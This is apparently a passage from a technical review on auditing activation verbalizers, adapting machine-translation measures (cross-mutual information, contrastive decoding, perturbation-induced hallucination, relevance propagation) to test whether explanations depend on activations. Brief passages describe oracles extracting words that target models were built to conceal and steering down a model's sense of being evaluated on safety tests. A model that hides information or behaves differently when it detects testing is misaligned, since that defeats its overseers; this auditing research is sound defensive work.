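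Translation researchers already measure the contribution of a source sentence this way. They use surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to a text. If a translation's surprisal drops a lot when the model is given the source sentence, the source has contributed a lot.

### Cross-mutual information in translation

Bugliarello, Mielke and colleagues (2020), in *It's Easier to Translate out of English than into it*, named the drop in surprisal cross-mutual information, or XMI. For a source sentence *s* and a human translation *t*:

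XMI = average of [ −log₂ q_LM(t) ] − average of [ −log₂ q_MT(t | s) ]

Here q_MT is a translation model, and q_LM is a language model of the target language that never receives the source sentence. The researchers used European Parliament speeches in 21 languages and kept only sentences that exist in all of them, so that content would not differ between languages. They trained 40 translation systems, one into English and one out of English for each of the other 20 languages, on about 190,000 sentences each. For the language model, they trained the decoder, the half of a translation system that produces the output, by itself on target-language sentences.

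An English test sentence had a surprisal of 154.2 bits under the language model. With the source sentence available, this fell to 57.3 bits on average, so the source contributed 96.9 bits. For translation out of English, it contributed 102.1 bits. BLEU, the standard quality score, which counts word sequences shared with a human translation, showed the opposite pattern, averaging 43.5 into English and 38.7 out of it. But BLEU scores for different target languages aren't comparable, because some languages express in one word what others express in five.

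Bugliarello and colleagues wanted to know which languages are hard to translate, so they computed XMI on human translations. A system that relied heavily on the source but misread it would therefore get a low XMI. An auditor of a verbalizer has no human-written explanations and has to score the verbalizer's own. This is an advantage for measuring dependence, because the activation's measured contribution can be large whether or not the explanation is correct.

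XMI also compares two separately trained models, and the researchers point out that the language model may not match the translation model's average output over source sentences. Some of the difference in surprisal could therefore come from differences between the models rather than from the source.

Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021) removed this confound in *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*. They studied systems that receive neighboring sentences as context *C* in addition to the source *x*, and defined conditional cross-mutual information, or CXMI:

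CXMI = average of log [ q(y | x, C) / q(y | x) ]

The same model *q* appears in the numerator and the denominator. The researchers randomly varied the number of context sentences from zero to four during training, so that the model learned to translate with and without context. They trained on about 200,000 sentence pairs each for English–German and English–French, in some cases after pretraining on 82 million or more.

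The first context sentence produced the largest gain. Further sentences added little, and in one setting more source-language context reduced the score. The pretrained model made better use of earlier target-language sentences but made almost no use of earlier source-language ones. One check of the measure used a test in which the model must choose the right German pronoun for "it". A sentence's CXMI correlated with whether context had turned a wrong choice into a right one, but the correlation was only about 0.37.

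One of their systems, which read the previous sentence through a separate component, chose the right German pronoun 42.9% of the time, compared with 43.0% for a system with no context. The model had access to the context but had not learned to use it during training. When the researchers hid random words of the current sentence during training to make the context more useful, accuracy rose to 47.6%. Similarly, a verbalizer that receives activations as input may not use them.

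### Contrasting the source with a random one

If a hallucinated translation owes nothing to its source, it should be about as probable under any other source. Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi (2023) built a decoding method on this idea in *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding*. Their system looks for a translation that maximizes the sum, over its tokens, of

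log [ p(yₜ | x, prefix) − λ · p(yₜ | x′, prefix) ]

where *x′* is another sentence picked at random from the same document and λ is 0.7. Suppose one word has probability 0.5 under both sources and another has 0.3 under the true source and 0.01 under the random one. Ordinary decoding favors the first word. After the subtraction the scores inside the logarithm are 0.15 and 0.293, so the second word wins.

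The researchers tested two multilingual models on 57 translation directions, most of them between languages with little training data. They roughly estimated hallucinations by counting translations with almost no character overlap with the human reference. On the larger model, M2M-100, these fell from 7.3% to 2.4%, and translations that repeat a phrase many times fell from 9.3% to 2.0%. On SMaLL-100, low-overlap translations fell from 5.6% to 2.5% and repetitive ones from 5.9% to 2.0%. The choice of random sentence made little difference, and using three random sentences instead of one raised average quality by only 0.1 point.

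The method also made M2M-100 produce English instead of the requested language more often, in 375 of 57,684 translations, up from 260. This may be because the random source was paired with the same target language, so the subtraction also penalized ordinary words of that language. A second contrast, against a request for the wrong language, reduced the number to 88. Average quality fell slightly on four directions between major languages, which had no hallucinations to begin with.

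Other researchers compare log-probabilities instead of probabilities. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) emphasizes what fine-tuning added by scoring tokens with (1+β) log p − β log p₀, where *p* is the token's probability under the fine-tuned model and *p₀* is its probability under the original. For models that answer questions about images, *Look Clearly Before Answering* (2026) subtracts a reference for the language prior, which it constructs from the model's early layers. Log-probability is much more sensitive to changes in rare words. A word that goes from one in a million to one in ten thousand gains 4.6 nats, but only about 0.0001 in probability.

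Sennrich and colleagues' results are good evidence that comparing a text's probability given the true source with its probability given a random one separates many detached hallucinations from translations. An auditor could apply the same comparison while a verbalizer writes, but this would change the explanations being audited. It also wouldn't remove a false detail that fits the topic, such as the Korean chronicle that an NLA invented.

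### From the gap to mutual information

To measure the activation's contribution without changing the explanation, the auditor lets the verbalizer write an explanation *z* from activation *h* and question *q*, then holds the text fixed. The auditor puts other activations *h′* in the slot, one at a time, and computes the probability of the same text under each. This takes one pass through the verbalizer per activation, because there is nothing to generate. The average of these probabilities, with the true activation included in its proper proportion, is

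p̄(z | q) = average over h′ of p(z | h′, q)

and the gap for this explanation is

gap(z, h) = log p(z | h, q) − log p̄(z | q)

The considerations that apply to a swap test apply to the choice of *h′* here.

Averaging the gap over activations, and over explanations sampled from each, gives

mean gap = average over h of Σ_z p(z | h, q) · log [ p(z | h, q) / p̄(z | q) ]

The sum over *z* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of explanations for one activation and the distribution for all of them. Its average over *h* is the mutual information I(H; Z) defined earlier. The mean gap is therefore the information that explanations carry about activations, for this question and this collection.

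We can check this measure on the verbalizer with one cheerful and one gloomy stock paragraph. If the two moods are equally common, the cheerful paragraph has probability 1 under a cheerful activation and 0.5 on average across activations. The difference in log-probability is log 2, which is about 0.69 nats or exactly one bit.

The mean gap is the mutual information only if the auditor scores explanations with the same distribution that produced them, which requires sampling at temperature 1 without discarding unlikely tokens. Torrielli and colleagues generated their 4.7 million NLA explanations by always taking the most probable token. The gap for any one of those explanations would still be meaningful, but the mean would not be the mutual information.

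The auditor must also average the probabilities before taking the logarithm. Suppose the collection contains only two activations, and a sentence has probability 0.99 under one and 0.01 under the other. The average is 0.5 and the gap is 0.68 nats. Averaging the two logarithms instead gives a gap of 2.30 nats, although a sentence can carry at most 0.69 nats about which of two equally likely activations produced it. Comparing each explanation with a single random activation gives the same inflated figure on average. That comparison therefore doesn't measure information, but it is still a valid test of dependence, because its mean is zero only if the explanations don't depend on the activation.

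Lek and colleagues' separation score is also a difference in log-probability, but its probabilities come from a judge who reads the explanation and answers a question, so it measures what the judge can recover. The mean gap uses the verbalizer's own probabilities and counts every regularity in the text, including ones no reader would notice. A separate test is needed to tell whether an explanation goes beyond its source text.

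There is good evidence that a verbalizer's probabilities can depend on the activation even when its printed answers don't show it. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested this in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, using four oracles and target models that each concealed one of twenty words. They compared the oracle's free answer with a forced choice, which was whichever of the twenty words the oracle gave the highest probability. Without activations, the oracle's input would be the same for all twenty words, so no method could be right more than 5% of the time.

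| Target model | Free answer correct | Forced choice correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% |

In nearly all the wrong free answers, the oracle named none of the twenty words and instead wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing. The researchers attribute this to competition between wordings, in which a generic word takes probability that would otherwise go to the right one. Even when none of twenty sampled answers contained the secret word, forced choice found it 23% to 30% of the time. An auditor who read only the samples would have concluded that the oracle had no information about the word.

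Forced choice compares different words under the same activation, so a word that the oracle favors under every activation can still win. The gap compares different activations for the same words. A similar comparison would correct forced choice for such favorites, by subtracting each candidate's log-probability averaged over other models' activations. Forced choice also requires a list of candidates, which an auditor looking for an unknown secret will not have.

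### Why an empty slot gives the wrong answer

Computing p̄ takes many passes, and a single run without the activation looks like a cheap substitute. Let r(z) be the probability of the explanation in that run. The gap against *r* splits into two parts:

log [ p(z | h, q) / r(z) ] = log [ p(z | h, q) / p̄(z | q) ] + log [ p̄(z | q) / r(z) ]

The average of the first part is the mutual information. The second part involves only *z*, and over the whole collection *z* follows the distribution p̄, so its average is another Kullback–Leibler divergence. Hence

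mean gap against r = I(H; Z) + KL[ p̄ ‖ r ]

The extra term reflects how strangely the verbalizer behaves when its slot is empty. It doesn't depend on whether the verbalizer distinguishes one activation from another.

In an extreme case the extra term is the entire result. Suppose a verbalizer can give only two answers, A and B. Every activation yields A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, while the empty slot yields A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9. Then

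mean gap against r = 0.9 · log(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.9) = 0.8 · log 9 ≈ 1.76 nats

All activations produce the same distribution, so p̄ is also (0.9, 0.1), and the information is zero. An auditor who used the empty slot would report a strong effect for a verbalizer that ignores which activation it receives. The auditor could notice the error here because the reported value exceeds 0.69 nats, the most information a choice between two answers can carry. Long explanations have no obvious limit of this kind, so the error could easily go unnoticed.

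A divergence is never negative, so the empty-slot gap can overstate the information but not understate it. If the mean gap is close to zero over a good sample of explanations, the explanations carry almost no information about the activations, and the auditor can stop after this low-compute run.

Fernandes and colleagues' solution, which is to train one model to work both with and without the extra input, would shrink the extra term. *Context-aware Neural Machine Translation for English-Japanese Business Scene Dialogues* (2023) does this for the same reason. A verbalizer would also need training with empty slots, to predict its own typical explanations. For an NLA, this would have to continue through the final stage of training, because its explanations keep changing.

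For a finished verbalizer, the auditor can collect a large sample of its explanations and fine-tune an ordinary language model on them, without giving it the activations. Using this model as *r* on new explanations gives a much tighter upper limit, because the divergence shrinks as the model gets better at imitating the verbalizer's overall output. Bugliarello and colleagues' decoder played a similar role for human translations.

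### The ceiling on the estimate

In practice the auditor computes p̄ from a limited number of activations, *K*, including the true one:

p̄_K(z | q) = (1/K) · [ p(z | h₁, q) + … + p(z | h_K, q) ]

One term in the bracket is p(z | h, q) itself and none is negative, so the average is at least p(z | h, q)/*K*. The gap is therefore at most log *K* for any explanation. This limit is 4.6 nats with 100 activations, 6.9 with 1,000 and 13.8 with a million.

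This estimate is a version of InfoNCE, a standard machine learning tool, that uses the verbalizer's probabilities in place of the scoring function researchers usually have to train. On average it is lower than the true information, and *Simpler, Faster, Stronger* (2021) states that it becomes exact as *K* grows. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) states that the estimate varies little from sample to sample, but that its error grows with the true information once that is well above the ceiling. An auditor could therefore get a repeatable figure that is far too low.

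Explanations from an NLA easily reach the ceiling. Torrielli and colleagues report that the released verbalizers write about 130 tokens per activation. If each token contributed 0.3 nats, an invented but modest figure, the explanation would contribute 39 nats, and the auditor would need nearly 10¹⁷ activations to measure that. With 1,000 activations, the estimate would be about 6.9 nats both for this verbalizer and for one whose explanations contributed only 15 nats, so the test could not show which was more informative.

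The ceiling is easier to interpret if the estimate is treated as a score on a matching task. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) shows that, apart from a constant, the estimate measures success at picking the true pair out of *K* candidates. A gap near log *K* means that the explanation fits its own activation far better than the other *K* − 1. If the other activations come from unrelated texts, the explanation may achieve this just by getting the topic right. Denamganaï uses "provenance" to mean which conversation an account came from, and warns against reporting it as truth.

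Leaving the true activation out of the average removes the ceiling, but the result tends to be too high. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* finds that this version has large bias and large variance when *K* is too small. For a long explanation, the wrong activations may all give the text an extremely small probability, and a single accidental near-match in the sample can change the answer by many nats. More generally, *Implicit Deep Adaptive Design* (2021) reports that lower bounds that work for any distribution, without access to its probabilities, need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the information. An auditor does have access to the verbalizer's probabilities, and can compare them with those of a language model trained on its explanations to get an upper bound.

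Asking for less text is probably the most useful change. A one-word answer to a specific question may carry only a nat or two, which the auditor can measure with a few hundred activations. For long explanations, the auditor can choose activations from closely matched texts, so that recognizing the topic is no longer enough. It also helps to report the share of explanations that come close to log *K*, since a mean just below the ceiling gives little indication of how much information lies above it.

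### Which words depend on the activation

An average over whole explanations doesn't show which words came from the activation. Fernandes and colleagues also computed CXMI for single words, and the highest-scoring words closely matched those that native speakers said they needed context for. In one example, German speakers had to know that the previous sentence was about a lie, *Lüge*, to translate "it" as the feminine pronoun *sie*. *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) develops the measure for single sentences and words.

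For a verbalizer, the probability of an explanation is a product over tokens, so its logarithm is a sum, and the gap splits exactly:

gap for token t = log p(zₜ | h, q, prefix) − log p̄(zₜ | q, prefix)

The second term is a weighted average over activations, in which each activation's weight is proportional to the probability that it would have produced the prefix. With these weights, the token gaps add up to the gap for the whole explanation, and the average gap for a token is the information it adds to the tokens before it.

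The weights explain why later tokens often have small gaps. Suppose half the activations come from texts about Tokyo and half from texts about Paris, and the verbalizer writes "Tokyo, the capital of Japan" or "Paris, the capital of France" without making a mistake. If the true activation comes from a Tokyo text, it gives the first word "Tokyo" probability 1, while the average over all activations is 0.5, so the gap is 0.69 nats. When the verbalizer reaches "Japan", the prefix has already ruled out every Paris activation. The remaining activations all give "Japan" probability 1, so the gap is zero.

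Yet "Japan" depends completely on the activation. If the auditor replaces the activation before the verbalizer starts writing, the word becomes "France". If the auditor replaces it after the verbalizer has written "Tokyo", the word stays "Japan", so the activation influenced this word through the prefix. Direct influence is the change in a token's probability when the activation changes and the prefix stays the same. Prefix-carried influence is the change caused by the different prefix that another activation would have produced.

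An auditor can separate the activation's effect from the prefix's by combining each activation with each prefix. Since the activation sits in the prompt, the auditor only has to place the chosen activation in the slot and supply the chosen prefix as if the verbalizer had written it. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, the explanation goes on to describe the tone of the text.

| Activation | City named in the prefix | Probability of "Japan" | Probability of "cheerful" |
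|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful text about Tokyo | Tokyo | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Gloomy text about Paris | Tokyo | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| Cheerful text about Tokyo | Paris | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| Gloomy text about Paris | Paris | 0.01 | 0.12 |

The log-probability of "Japan" depends on the prefix, and that of "cheerful" depends on the activation. The mixed rows are the informative ones but also the least reliable, because they pair an activation with a prefix that the verbalizer would hardly ever have written from it. Its behavior there may be as unrepresentative as its behavior with an empty slot.

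To score direct influence over many activations, the auditor can hold the prefix fixed and use an equal-weight average in place of the weighted one. These scores no longer add up to the information in the explanation. For example, a verbalizer might write "cheerful" and then use the activation again to write "happy". "Happy" would show direct influence but add no new information, because "cheerful" had already conveyed the mood. Attribution methods from machine translation instead divide each prediction into shares for the source and the prefix.

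The ceiling also affects the weighted token gaps, because their sum cannot exceed log *K*. With 1,000 activations, the limit is 6.9 nats, which an explanation averaging 0.3 nats per token would reach after about 23 tokens. The remaining hundred tokens would show gaps near zero even if the verbalizer were still drawing new details from the activation, because no other activation in the sample could have produced the prefix. Equal-weight scores don't fall to zero for this reason, so they are better for measuring the later part of a long explanation.

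A small gap can have several causes. The word may be a piece of grammar that any activation would allow, or it may come from the verbalizer's prior, like the stereotyped answers in Li and colleagues' experiments. The sample may also be too small to show a larger gap, or the word may repeat what the prefix has already established. If the prefix names the wrong city, the country and language that follow will also be wrong, and they will make the mistake look better supported.

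An auditor should count such a group of claims as one piece of evidence. With an Activation Oracle, the auditor can also ask about the country in a separate run, where no prefix supplies the answer. If the gap for "Japan" is large in that run, the activation can support the claim without the word "Tokyo". An NLA does not accept questions, but the auditor can write the opening words of its explanation, such as "The country in this text is", and measure the gap for the next word. The opening words should not give away the answer.

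## Degrading the activation in steps

Replacing an activation completely shows whether an explanation depends on it, but not what happens when the activation is only partly readable. An auditor can test this by degrading the activation in steps. Machine translation researchers have damaged source sentences since 2018 to make systems hallucinate, because hallucinations are too rare in ordinary translations to collect easily.

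### Provoking hallucinations in translation

Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, used the word "hallucinations" for translations "completely untethered from the source material". (Later papers cite this work as Lee et al.) They inserted one extra token into a sentence the system had translated acceptably. According to *Hallucination*, an online summary of the paper, they tried common, rare and mid-frequency tokens as well as punctuation, in several positions. They compared translations using an adjusted BLEU score that counts only shared words and pairs of words. They tested only sentences whose translations scored above 0.09 against the human reference. If the translation after the insertion scored 0.01 or less, they called it a hallucination.

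Perturbing the input could make the system hallucinate on 73% of the sentences in a German–English test set when it always took the most probable token, and on 48% when it searched among several candidate translations. The system was a recurrent network, an older design than the Transformer used in current language models. A very small Transformer hallucinated about 15% of the time. Training on perturbed sentences helped, but mainly against the kinds of insertion used in training.

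A small change to the input makes a translation system hallucinate on some sentences much more often than on others. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) suspected that memorized sentences were more vulnerable. They trained ten Transformers on different subsets of 160,000 sentence pairs and measured memorization by how much better the models translated each sentence when it had been in the training set. They then added each of 30 common tokens to the front of the 100 most memorized sentences and 100 random others. At least one token caused a hallucination in 51 of the memorized sentences and 1 of the random ones. When they measured memorization more crudely, by exact matches with the reference, the counts were 8 and 4.

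A verbalizer may also have memorized explanations for some of its training texts, so an auditor should test it mainly on texts it was not trained on.

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, developed the approach into a recipe for matched pairs, each with one good translation and one hallucination. They applied it to an English–Chinese system:

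1. Pick 50,000 sentence pairs at random from the training data. The source sentences were 30 tokens long, and the researchers cut the translations off at 15.
2. Perturb the source sentences in three separate ways: misspell words by deleting characters with probability 0.1, title-case words with probability 0.1, or insert one random token at the beginning. The inserted token is a punctuation mark or comes from the 100 most frequent tokens, the 100 least frequent, or 100 sampled from the rest.
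3. Keep a sentence only if the translation of its original version has a BLEU score above 0.3 against the human reference, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Count the translation of the perturbed sentence as a hallucination if its BLEU score is below 0.03 against the original translation and below 0.5 against the perturbed source. The last condition excludes outputs that merely copy the source.

Misspelling produced 623 pairs, title-casing 270 and insertion 1,307. In one pair, removing a few letters from a sentence about the group Republicans Abroad changed its translation to a statement about administrators' right to delete comments. Xu and colleagues also separated repetitive hallucinations from fluent ones and used the pairs to study how the system's use of the source differs when it hallucinates.

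Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, applied the same perturbations to larger systems translating from English into 31 languages. Hallucinations almost disappeared for languages with plenty of training data. The quality of the original translation had almost no correlation with hallucination after the perturbation (−0.03 to −0.01). With ChatGPT and GPT-4, almost every hallucination went away when the researchers sampled again, and they suggest that such cases may be bad luck. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022) uses resampling to repair translations that a detector flags, generating several alternatives and keeping the best-scoring one. A single output after damage is therefore weak evidence that the damage caused the change.

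### Why a single small change is not enough

These tests detect outputs that change sharply after a tiny change in the input. A verbalizer dominated by its prior fails in the opposite way, because its output does not change. If it wrote the same paragraph for every activation, Xu and colleagues' criteria would detect no hallucinations. They would also detect none for an excellent verbalizer that can read a slightly noisy activation.

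More damage to the activation distinguishes the two verbalizers, because the excellent one eventually has to change its explanation as the content disappears, and the other does not. The auditor therefore needs a damage curve, which records how the explanations change as the activation goes from intact to retaining nothing of the original.

### How to damage an activation

Many verbalizers rescale the activations they receive, so shrinking an activation, the obvious way to weaken it, has no effect. Karvonen and colleagues' Activation Oracle discards the activation's length. The code for Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLA sets every activation to length 1, then multiplies it by a fixed constant. An auditor who shrank activations for either verbalizer would get a perfectly flat curve, regardless of how much the verbalizer relies on its prior. In their basic form, Patchscopes and SelfIE insert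 the activation without rescaling it, so shrinking it can affect their output.

An auditor with access to the code can instead lower the strength applied after this rescaling. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of strength on a verbalizer for sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large dictionary of directions, each meant to represent one concept. They added each direction at a strength α relative to the typical length of the vectors already in the slots. A judge compared the verbalizer's explanations of 1,000 directions with reference descriptions.

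| Strength α | Explanations agreeing with the reference |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18.9% |
| 0.10 | 50.6% |
| 0.20 | 52.3% |
| 0.60 | 53.6% |
| 1.00 | 52.7% |

The flat stretch between 0.10 and 1.00 shows that a verbalizer can depend on its input and still change very little over a tenfold range of strengths, so a test that stops early could miss the dependence. But Meng and colleagues trained a separate verbalizer at each strength, so their results show how weak a signal a verbalizer can learn to read, not how a trained one responds when its usual signal weakens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their NLA is sensitive to its constant. Strength also affects how much a verbalizer hallucinates. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, training with stronger injection raised the score on a hallucination test from 79% to 85%, where higher is better. The researchers suggest that a single token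 rarely determines a language model's whole answer, and that a stronger activation helps overcome this.

Reducing the strength to zero leaves the slot effectively empty, which a verbalizer has not learned to handle. It is safer to keep the length fixed and turn the vector in a new direction. Since all activations share a large common part, the auditor should leave that part alone. Let *m* be the corpus mean and *d* = *h* − *m* the part specific to this text. The auditor picks a second vector *e* with the same length as *d* and at right angles to it, and computes

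h(θ) = m + cos θ · d + sin θ · e

and then rescales the result to the length of *h*. At 0° this is the original activation. At 45° it contains *d* and *e* in equal amounts, and at 90° nothing specific to the text remains.

For random noise, the auditor draws a random vector, subtracts its component along *d*, and scales the remainder to the right length. To mix in another real activation *h′*, the auditor uses *h′* − *m* as *e*. This vector won't be exactly at right angles to *d*, but it should be close enough if *h′* comes from an unrelated text. The curve then ends at a real activation, apart from its length, so the last step is an ordinary swap.

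If the verbalizer receives several activations, the auditor has to damage all of them. *Building Better Activation Oracles* includes a test in which an oracle explains why a model is about to backtrack in its reasoning. The original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given only the last activation and 2.10 when given the last fifty, so useful information was spread over many positions, and damaging just one might change very little. Independent noise at each position could also partly average out, so using the same random direction at every position is a stricter test.

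### What to record at each step

Steps of 15° give seven points from 0° to 90°. The auditor uses one vector *e* for a whole curve, then repeats the curve with other vectors, since a single random direction may be unusually harmful or harmless. Four directions, with five explanations for each at every step, require 125 explanations per activation, because the undamaged step needs only one set of five. The prompt must stay the same throughout. Li and colleagues found that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning lowered the LatentQA verbalizer's score by 0.044 on average, which could be mistaken for an effect of mild damage.

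Three quantities are worth plotting:

- **Similarity to the undamaged explanations.** As in a swap test, the reference levels come from repeated undamaged explanations and from explanations of unrelated texts.
- **Specific claims.** Zhao and colleagues extract proper nouns and numbers, which a program can count. The auditor should count those that the source text supports separately from those it doesn't.
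- **Abstention.** This is the share of explanations that decline to answer or admit that the content is unclear. Repetitive or garbled outputs should have a count of their own, as in Xu and colleagues' split.

The auditor should measure uncertainty from the verbalizer's answers instead of prompting it for a confidence score. In the study of oracle confidence by Torrielli and colleagues, stated scores gave no useful signal on any of four oracles. Agreement among twenty sampled answers was the best-calibrated measure for free text.

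If token probabilities are available, the auditor can also plot the log-probability of one fixed, undamaged explanation at each step. This matters most for yes/no questions. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that oracles based on Qwen models often answer "No" by default. On one test for sycophancy, the original oracle's printed answers were right half the time, no better than chance. But ranking the cases by the probability the oracle gave "Yes" relative to "No" put a true case above a false one 83% of the time.

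### Reading the curve

Suppose a source text states that the ferry *Maren* left Oban on 14 March with 212 passengers, which gives four details to check. Random noise is added to the activation in steps, and two verbalizers each write ten explanations at every step. All results here are invented averages. Explanations of the same undamaged activation have a similarity of about 0.73, and explanations of unrelated texts about 0.10.

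| Damage | A: similarity | A: right / wrong details | A: abstains | B: similarity | B: right / wrong details | B: abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.72 | 3.6 / 0.3 | 0% | 0.74 | 3.7 / 0.3 | 0% |
| 30° | 0.66 | 2.9 / 0.3 | 0% | 0.72 | 3.6 / 0.4 | 0% |
| 45° | 0.51 | 1.4 / 0.4 | 10% | 0.41 | 1.8 / 2.1 | 0% |
| 60° | 0.29 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 40% | 0.11 | 0.0 / 3.9 | 0% |
| 90° | 0.12 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 80% | 0.10 | 0.0 / 4.0 | 0% |

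Verbalizer A loses detail gradually. It drops the passenger count and the date first, then the names, and writes vaguely about sea travel before it stops giving an explanation. This supports the view that A takes its details from the activation and leaves out those it can't recover. It would also make A's explanation of the undamaged activation more credible, because A didn't invent details to replace the ones it lost.

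Verbalizer B's explanations change abruptly, and by 60° they describe a different event just as fluently, perhaps a train leaving Lyon with 340 passengers. B never abstains. It does depend on its activation, but its explanations don't show when it can no longer read that activation. They contain close to four details at every step, so an auditor who counted the details without checking them against the source would see no change. If B can't read some intact activations, its explanations of those will look like all the others.

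At 45° the averages are misleading. A's ten explanations all have a similarity near 0.5, because each has lost about half its content. B's average of 0.41 comes from five explanations near 0.72 and five near 0.10. Averaging across activations can mislead in the same way. If explanations change abruptly at 30° for one text, 50° for another and 70° for a third, the average over many texts declines smoothly, as if each explanation lost detail gradually. An auditor should therefore look at individual explanations and curves before averaging.

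A third verbalizer might have a similarity of 0.70 at every step, including 90°. If its explanations of unrelated texts are also this similar to one another, the activation has little effect on what it writes. The curve must stay flat all the way to 90° to support this conclusion, because a verbalizer whose curve is flat only up to 60° may just tolerate noise. The evidence is stronger when the degradation ends at another real activation.

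To judge whether a curve falls too early, the auditor can also measure the angle between the mean-subtracted activations for two paraphrases of the same text. If explanations change completely at a smaller angle than this, they probably depend more on incidental wording than on content. If a claim survives heavy damage, the activation may encode it strongly, or the prior may favor it. The prior is the more likely source if the claim is still common after random noise has moved the activation 90° from its original direction.

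Existing verbalizers that answer questions appear closer to B than to A. Zhao and colleagues tested three on intact activations from 250 one-sentence clinical summaries. The verbalizers invented a patient name in 87% to 99% of cases and gave the correct one in at most 9%. They also answered at least 99.9% of questions in the study's main benchmark, so their abstention curves would probably stay near zero however much the activations were degraded. Zhao and colleagues' own system, which reconstructs the source text before answering, invented names in only 10% of cases but gave the correct name in only 3%.

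Training may explain why a system makes up an answer instead of abstaining. Raunak and colleagues deliberately added wrong sentence pairs to a translation system's training data. In one version, they paired each of 21 target sentences with 1,000 unrelated source sentences. The system trained on these pairs translated a German sentence about an unpleasant situation as a football player's remark about a victory. Similarly, *Building Better Activation Oracles* replaces the earlier oracles' training questions because the answers were often hard to retrieve from the activations, which may have encouraged guessing.

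The damage curve can also test whether a filter catches inventions. In the same paper, an oracle named a hidden word correctly 46.6% of the time. Keeping only the cases where at least eight of ten samples agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the cases. An auditor can check whether agreement falls as damage increases. At 60°, the filter will reject B's answers if B invents a different event each time, but accept them if it invents the same train every time.

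### How unnatural vectors mislead

A damaged activation is usually a vector that the target model would never produce, so a sudden jump may be a reaction to strange input rather than to missing content. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) reports that models can detect both randomly zeroed entries and added random noise. The researchers applied the damage to every token of a sentence at every layer, which is far more than altering one vector. Still, a verbalizer is also a language model, and it might describe the noise itself, for example as corrupted text or an unfamiliar language. An auditor could mistake this description for an invention from the prior.

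Mixing in another real activation avoids random noise, but a verbalizer can read the mixture as one coherent idea. In two selected examples, Meng and colleagues added pairs of dictionary directions. Love and enthusiasm plus coffee produced "love of coffee", and rivers plus overflowing produced "river overflow". Similarly, halfway between a ferry text and a text about a strike, an explanation might describe a strike by ferry workers. Neither text supports this, even though the verbalizer would have read both activations correctly. The auditor should therefore check claims against both source texts and treat a plausible blend separately from an invention unrelated to either.

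The auditor can also damage the source text, using Xu and colleagues' misspellings at increasing rates, and let the target model compute a new activation from it. Every vector is then one that the target model produces itself. But the target model may recognize the misspelled words and produce nearly the same activation, so a flat curve could be due to its reading ability rather than the verbalizer's prior. The auditor can account for this by plotting the explanations against the angle between the old and new activations, after subtracting the mean from both. This also puts both kinds of damage on one scale. If explanations change abruptly at 45° under random noise but gradually when misspellings turn the activation by 45°, the abrupt change was probably a reaction to the noise.

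Steering makes a more targeted change by adding a chosen direction to the target model's activations while it runs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it to reduce Claude Opus 4.6's internal representation of being tested by increasing amounts on nine safety evaluations. In six of them, the NLA's explanations hardly mentioned testing even without steering. In the other three, mentions fell steadily as the steering grew stronger. This is good evidence that the NLA responds to the strength of that one concept, but it doesn't show whether the NLA loses other details gradually or replaces them with invented ones.

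A gradual curve under natural damage does not rule out confabulation when the input is intact. Raunak and colleagues traced hallucinations under perturbation to memorized sentences, but linked those that occur without perturbation to wrong pairs in the training data. The Korean chronicle in the NLA's explanation was an error of this second kind, and it would already be present at 0°. A damage curve measures similarity to the undamaged explanation, so an error in that explanation counts as original content.

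## Source-share attribution in machine translation

Swapping or damaging an input to see how the output responds takes many runs, but attribution methods can work from a single run. They trace the model's internal computation and divide the credit for each predicted token between the source sentence and the prefix. The fraction credited to the source is the source share. If a hallucinated translation depends little on its source, it should have a low source share, and a detector could find it without a reference translation or a second model. Several studies in machine translation have tested this idea, with conflicting results.

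### Layerwise relevance propagation

Most of this research used Transformers with an encoder, which turns the source sentence into one vector per token, and a decoder, which writes the translation. Each decoder layer uses attention to gather information first from the prefix (the translation so far) and then from the encoder's vectors. Attention averages vectors using weights that the model computes anew for each token.

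Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, adapted a method from image recognition called layerwise relevance propagation, or LRP. It starts from the logit of the most probable next token, which is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. LRP treats this score as one unit of relevance and passes it backward through the layers to the input tokens. Under the conservation principle, the total stays the same throughout:

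1 = total relevance in the last layer = … = total relevance of the inputs

Relevance belongs to individual neurons, which here means single numbers within the vectors. Suppose neuron *j* has relevance Rⱼ. Each neuron *i* in the layer below adds an amount zᵢⱼ to it, which is the value of neuron *i* times the weight connecting the two. The alpha-beta rule passes relevance down in proportion to these amounts:

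R(i←j) = Rⱼ · [ α · z⁺ᵢⱼ / z⁺ⱼ + β · z⁻ᵢⱼ / z⁻ⱼ ], with α + β = 1

Here z⁺ᵢⱼ equals zᵢⱼ if zᵢⱼ is positive and zero otherwise, and z⁺ⱼ is the sum of all the positive amounts that neuron *j* receives. The terms with a superscript minus are defined the same way for negative amounts. Voita and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0, so only positive amounts receive relevance.

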